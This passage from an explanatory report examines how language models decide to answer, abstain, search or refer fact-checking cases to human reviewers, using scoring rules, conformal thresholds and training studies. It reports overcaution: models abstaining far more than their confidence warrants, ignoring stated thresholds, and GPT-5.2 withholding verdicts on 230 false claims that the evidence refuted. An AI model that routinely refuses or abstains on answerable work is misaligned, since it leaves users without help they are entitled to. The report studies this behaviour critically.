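The simplest way to apply the rule is to state the points for each outcome in the prompt and let the model choose. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this on text-only factual questions. The prompt tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. An answer that is right with probability *p* earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, so answering beats abstaining only if *p* is above 70%. The prompt also asks for a confidence score and gives five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

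On PopQA, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the questions and got 53.3% of those wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56.4% and got 35.5% of those wrong. Zong and colleagues then asked the model for its best guess on each question where it had abstained. These guesses showed that it had withheld 63.6% of its wrong answers and 19.2% of its right ones, so the abstentions were far from random.

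Under the announced rewards, the average score rose from about −0.05 to 0.34 points per question, but never answering would have scored 0.40. A plain instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain scored about 0.45, because GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions and got 78% of those right. The instruction is hard to rely on, though, because it made the small model Llama 3 8B abstain on nearly everything.

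GPT-5 mini also did not respond to the rewards as if it were calculating its expected score. When Zong and colleagues raised the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but the error rate among its answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they offered 40 points for abstaining, which was more than any answer could earn, the model still gave about two thirds of its correct answers.

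Moon found the same thing more clearly in 12 versions of small open text models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Even when the prompt supplied the probability that an answer was right, the models barely compared it with the threshold. The option to abstain affected their replies much more than the threshold did. Larger models do somewhat better, as Kalai and colleagues showed in a test of four commercial models.

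### Confidence does drive abstention, loosely

Kumaran and colleagues studied more closely what makes a model abstain, again using only text. GPT-4o first answered their 1,000 questions without an option to abstain and got 63.7% right. When it answered them again with that option, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right.

That is a small gain in accuracy for a large loss of coverage. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 4 and an abstention a penalty of 1, GPT-4o's total penalty per 100 questions fell from 145 to 110, but abstaining on every question would have reduced it to 100. The prompt encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

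GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence much more closely than the difficulty of the question. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, with a gradual change on either side. When they altered Gemma 3 27B's hidden states to shift it from strongly unsure to strongly sure, abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Accuracy among the answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the extra answers were nearly as accurate as the rest. Gemma's confidence evidently controlled its abstentions but was not a good guide to which answers were right.

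Kumaran and colleagues also told the models how confident they had to be to answer. GPT-4o abstained more as this threshold rose, but it didn't follow the threshold closely. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although its instructions were to answer. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions when told to answer if its confidence was above 10%.

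A separate program could instead apply the threshold to the model's answer probabilities. GPT-4o's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90. If that figure holds for the 1,000 test questions, a program that kept only the 43.4% of answers with the highest probabilities would have been right on at least 80% of them, compared with 69.1% when GPT-4o itself chose which questions to answer.

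### Setting a threshold from past verdicts

A program needs a threshold that fits the model's real error rate, and conformal methods set one from past cases with known answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes the standard recipe. Suppose a developer has 99 old posts and wants to miss the right verdict at most 10% of the time. For each post, the developer subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct verdict from 1, so a high score means that the truth surprised the model. The threshold is the score at position

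⌈(1 − 0.10) × (99 + 1)⌉ = 90

when the scores run from lowest to highest. Say the 90th score is 0.70. For a new post, the program keeps every verdict with a probability of at least 0.30. If "true" has 80% and "false" 20%, only "true" remains and the program answers. If they have 55% and 45%, both remain and it abstains.

On average, the remaining verdicts will include the right one for at least 90% of new posts, but the error rate among the posts the program answers can exceed 10%. If it abstains on half of 100 posts, all ten misses can fall among the 50 it answers, for an error rate of 20%.

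Other methods directly limit the error rate among the answers a system gives. The developer counts the errors that a given threshold would have let through in the past, then calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If 5 of the 100 verdicts let through were wrong, the true rate is below about 9% with 90% confidence, so the threshold meets a 10% target. With 6 errors, it would narrowly miss. A developer who tries many thresholds has to allow for the chance that one passes by luck.

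Both guarantees require the new posts to be like a random draw from the same pool as the old ones. This condition is called exchangeability, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, stresses that conformal guarantees depend on it. When it holds, thresholds carry over well to new data. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) repeatedly split test sets at random and fitted a threshold on one half to give a chosen abstention rate. On the other half, the actual rate differed from the chosen one by less than 1.2 percentage points on average.

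### Why old news gives the wrong threshold

A confidence threshold that works on a random half of last year's news may not work on tomorrow's. In the earlier example, a model states 80% confidence on flood posts both before and after its cutoff. If it gets 90 of 100 old posts right, answering them all incurs a penalty of 40, compared with 100 for abstaining, so the developer sets the threshold at 80%. If it then gets only 60 of 100 new posts right, it still answers all of them under the same threshold, and the penalty rises to 160. The developer couldn't detect the drop in accuracy from the confidence scores, because they haven't changed.

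Several text-only studies have tested how well thresholds work after such changes, though none compared material from before and after a training cutoff. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fitted thresholds for small models with a target of at most 10% errors among answers, then changed the topics, the mix of right answers or the available options. A threshold on the model's highest probability missed the target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. A score that combined several signs of uncertainty missed it in 3 to 5, not far above the one failure in ten that the method allows even without any change. Conformal sets like the one in the example missed it in 9 to 14. Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for a change nobody has seen before.

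In Moon's study, an external threshold worked well at a 50% target when Moon fitted it to the same kind of questions it was tested on. But when Moon fitted it to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to another set, PopQA, it did worse at a 75% target than offering the model "I abstain" as an answer.

A stricter threshold is only a partial defence, because some wrong answers come with high confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that hallucinated answers had an average confidence of 0.84 before the model reasoned and 0.76 afterwards, the highest of any type of failure it compared. A system with a 75% threshold would still give many of these answers.

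Searching changes the scores too, so a threshold fitted before a search doesn't fit afterwards. Xu, Wu and colleagues let their model zoom in on parts of the picture as well as answer or abstain. They kept the highest score from any view, so zooming could raise a claim's score but never lower it, whether the claim was true or false. With the threshold fitted before zooming, the error rate exceeded its limit in almost every trial. When they fitted the threshold to the scores after zooming, the error rate stayed within the limit, and at a 10% limit the model could answer 32% of the claims instead of 23%. The same precaution applies to web searches, although zooming itself would not show which town was under water in the Tarnbeck photograph.

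For breaking news, the best past cases are therefore posts that the model judged with search switched on and that were newer than its training data at the time. VeriTaS's quarterly sets could supply some of these, but never posts from the same day. A developer can at least watch for changes from one set to the next. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, looking for sudden changes in how often the model gave each answer caught 95–99% of the shifts in the mix of correct answers that confidence monitors had missed.

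### Training a model to search only when needed

Instead of setting a threshold, a developer can train the model to decide when to search. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *MMSearch-R1* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model. When given a question about a picture, the model could answer immediately, search with the picture, or search with a text query, up to a limit of two searches. The training reward was highest for a right answer from memory, somewhat lower for a right answer after a search, and lowest for a wrong answer. If searching reduces the reward for a right answer by a tenth, the model earns more on average by searching when 0.9 times its chance of being right after a search is greater than its chance of being right without one. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right should search if that would raise its chance above about 67%.

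The training questions had to include some that needed a search and some that didn't. Wu and colleagues ran an earlier version of the model eight times on each question. If any run got the answer without searching, they counted the question as needing no search. The final set had about 3,400 questions that needed a search and 1,600 that didn't.

The table compares the trained model with the original model, which had to make both searches every time. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column gives the share of permitted searches that the trained model made.

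| Question set | Original, always searching | Trained model | Searches made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five sets | 51.6 | 54.6 | 67.1% |
| SimpleVQA, factual questions | 51.6 | 57.4 | 42.5% |
| MMSearch, pictures from recent news | 52.2 | 53.8 | 88.5% |
| LiveVQA, recently collected questions | 48.0 | 48.4 | 76.2% |

The trained model made a third fewer searches and was 3 points more accurate. It nearly matched the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which averaged 55.1% when it always searched. But both improvements were smaller on the recent material, where the model could recall less.

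The selective search policy mostly saves money, and the extra accuracy doesn't show that skipping searches helps. Training also taught the model to write better queries and use the results better, and the trained model beat the original even when both had to search every time. When Wu and colleagues removed the search penalty or the balanced training questions, the model searched almost constantly and earned slightly higher rewards.

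Later work has refined the penalty. Before training, *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tests what the model knows, then uses the results to teach it when to search. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that penalising every search can suppress necessary ones, so it penalises a search only if the model had already answered that question correctly without tools. A single attempt decides this, which would be unreliable for news verdicts because a model that guesses between "true" and "false" is right half the time.

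For difficult material, training can also lead to more searching. In *MTA-Agent* (2026), training raised the use of web search from 72% of cases to 99% and reverse image search from 55% to 79%. The trained model averaged 48.7% on six sets of search questions, compared with 36.6% for the original Qwen3-VL-8B. A system that checks breaking news could reasonably search this often from the start, since an unnecessary search does much less harm than a wrong verdict and the model can't have learned about the event in training.

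MMSearch-R1's reward gives no credit for abstaining, so a model whose search finds nothing does no worse by guessing. A news checker trained this way would still need a separate rule for when to abstain.

### What too much caution costs

A system can also abstain when it has enough evidence to answer. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested text-only claims about news from November 2025, with evidence from before and after each event and three possible verdicts: "real", "fake" and "ambiguous". They examined GPT-5.2's answers to 1,390 false claims labelled as refutable with the evidence available on the day of the headline.

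| GPT-5.2's answer | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fake (correct) | 1,157 | 83.24% |
| Ambiguous | 147 | 10.58% |
| No output | 83 | 5.97% |
| Real | 3 | 0.22% |

Only three of the 233 errors were wrong verdicts, and in the other 230 the model gave no definite verdict. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong verdict and 1 for an abstention, answering those 230 cases would have reduced the total penalty if the model had got more than 75% of them right.

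Some of the 230 may not have been excessive caution. One claim was that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 labelled it ambiguous because the coverage did not corroborate the demand. Xu, Jin and colleagues consider this too cautious because they believe the evidence contradicted the claim. But their evidence consists of headlines, sources and dates, and headlines rarely rule out a private remark. If nothing in them contradicted the claim, "not enough information" was the right verdict. Xu, Jin and colleagues attribute the missing outputs to safety filters that reacted to sensitive topics. The test's general limit of 128 tokens per answer may also have contributed, since it cut off several other models before they reached a verdict.

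The same caution helped GPT-5.2 when there was less evidence. Material from at least three days before the event was not enough to settle 3,698 of the 4,392 claims. With only that material, GPT-5.2 gave the right answer 80.7% of the time and had the highest macro-F1 of the 18 models in the main test. Llama 3.3 70B, which kept answering "real" or "fake", was right only 23.7% of the time. Training GPT-5.2 to commit more often might help it catch some of the 230 false claims, but it could also bring back verdicts without enough evidence in the first hours of a story.

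### When to hand the case to a person

So far, abstaining has carried a fixed penalty of 1. If the case then goes to a human checker, the penalty depends on what the checker does with it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that the output of the whole system is then what matters, and treats a fixed penalty for abstaining as a special case.

Suppose a review carries a penalty of 0.5 and the checker is wrong 5% of the time. If an error carries a penalty of 4, handing over the case has an expected penalty of 0.5 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.7. For the Tarnbeck post, this is worse than searching first (0.51 or 0.60) but better than abstaining after a search has failed. Searching first and handing over only the unresolved cases lowers the average to about 0.44. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision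 Support* (2026) derives break-even points from the same two quantities, the penalty for a review and the expert's error rate.

With these values, review is better than abstention only if the checker gets fewer than one in eight of the referred cases wrong. These are the hard cases, so the checker will make more errors than usual. Two experts agreed on only 65% of the medical items in M2-Verify. A person who reads the same misleading pages as the model may also make the same mistake. Review is most useful when the checker can get information the model can't, for example by recognising the street, telephoning the photographer or asking a munitions specialist.

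High stakes also favour review, because the penalty for review itself stays the same while the penalties for a wrong verdict and for abstaining grow. If the claim is a false evacuation order, and the penalty is 40 for a wrong verdict and 10 for abstaining, the same review has a total penalty of 2.5, a quarter of the penalty for abstaining.

Checkers' time limits how many posts a system can refer to them. If a service received 10,000 posts a day and abstained as often as GPT-4o did in Kumaran and colleagues' test, it would refer 5,660 of them. Reviewing those at half an hour each would occupy more than 350 people working eight-hour days. Yang warns that abstention can shift the burden to reviewers. A service on that scale would have to reserve review for posts that are spreading fast or could lead people into danger, and tell users that it couldn't reach a verdict on the rest.

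The system can reduce a checker's work by handing over only the part it can't settle. If a picture search traces the Tarnbeck photograph to Valencia in 2024, the system can report that at once. A checker could then make one call to the town hall to find out whether the dam broke.
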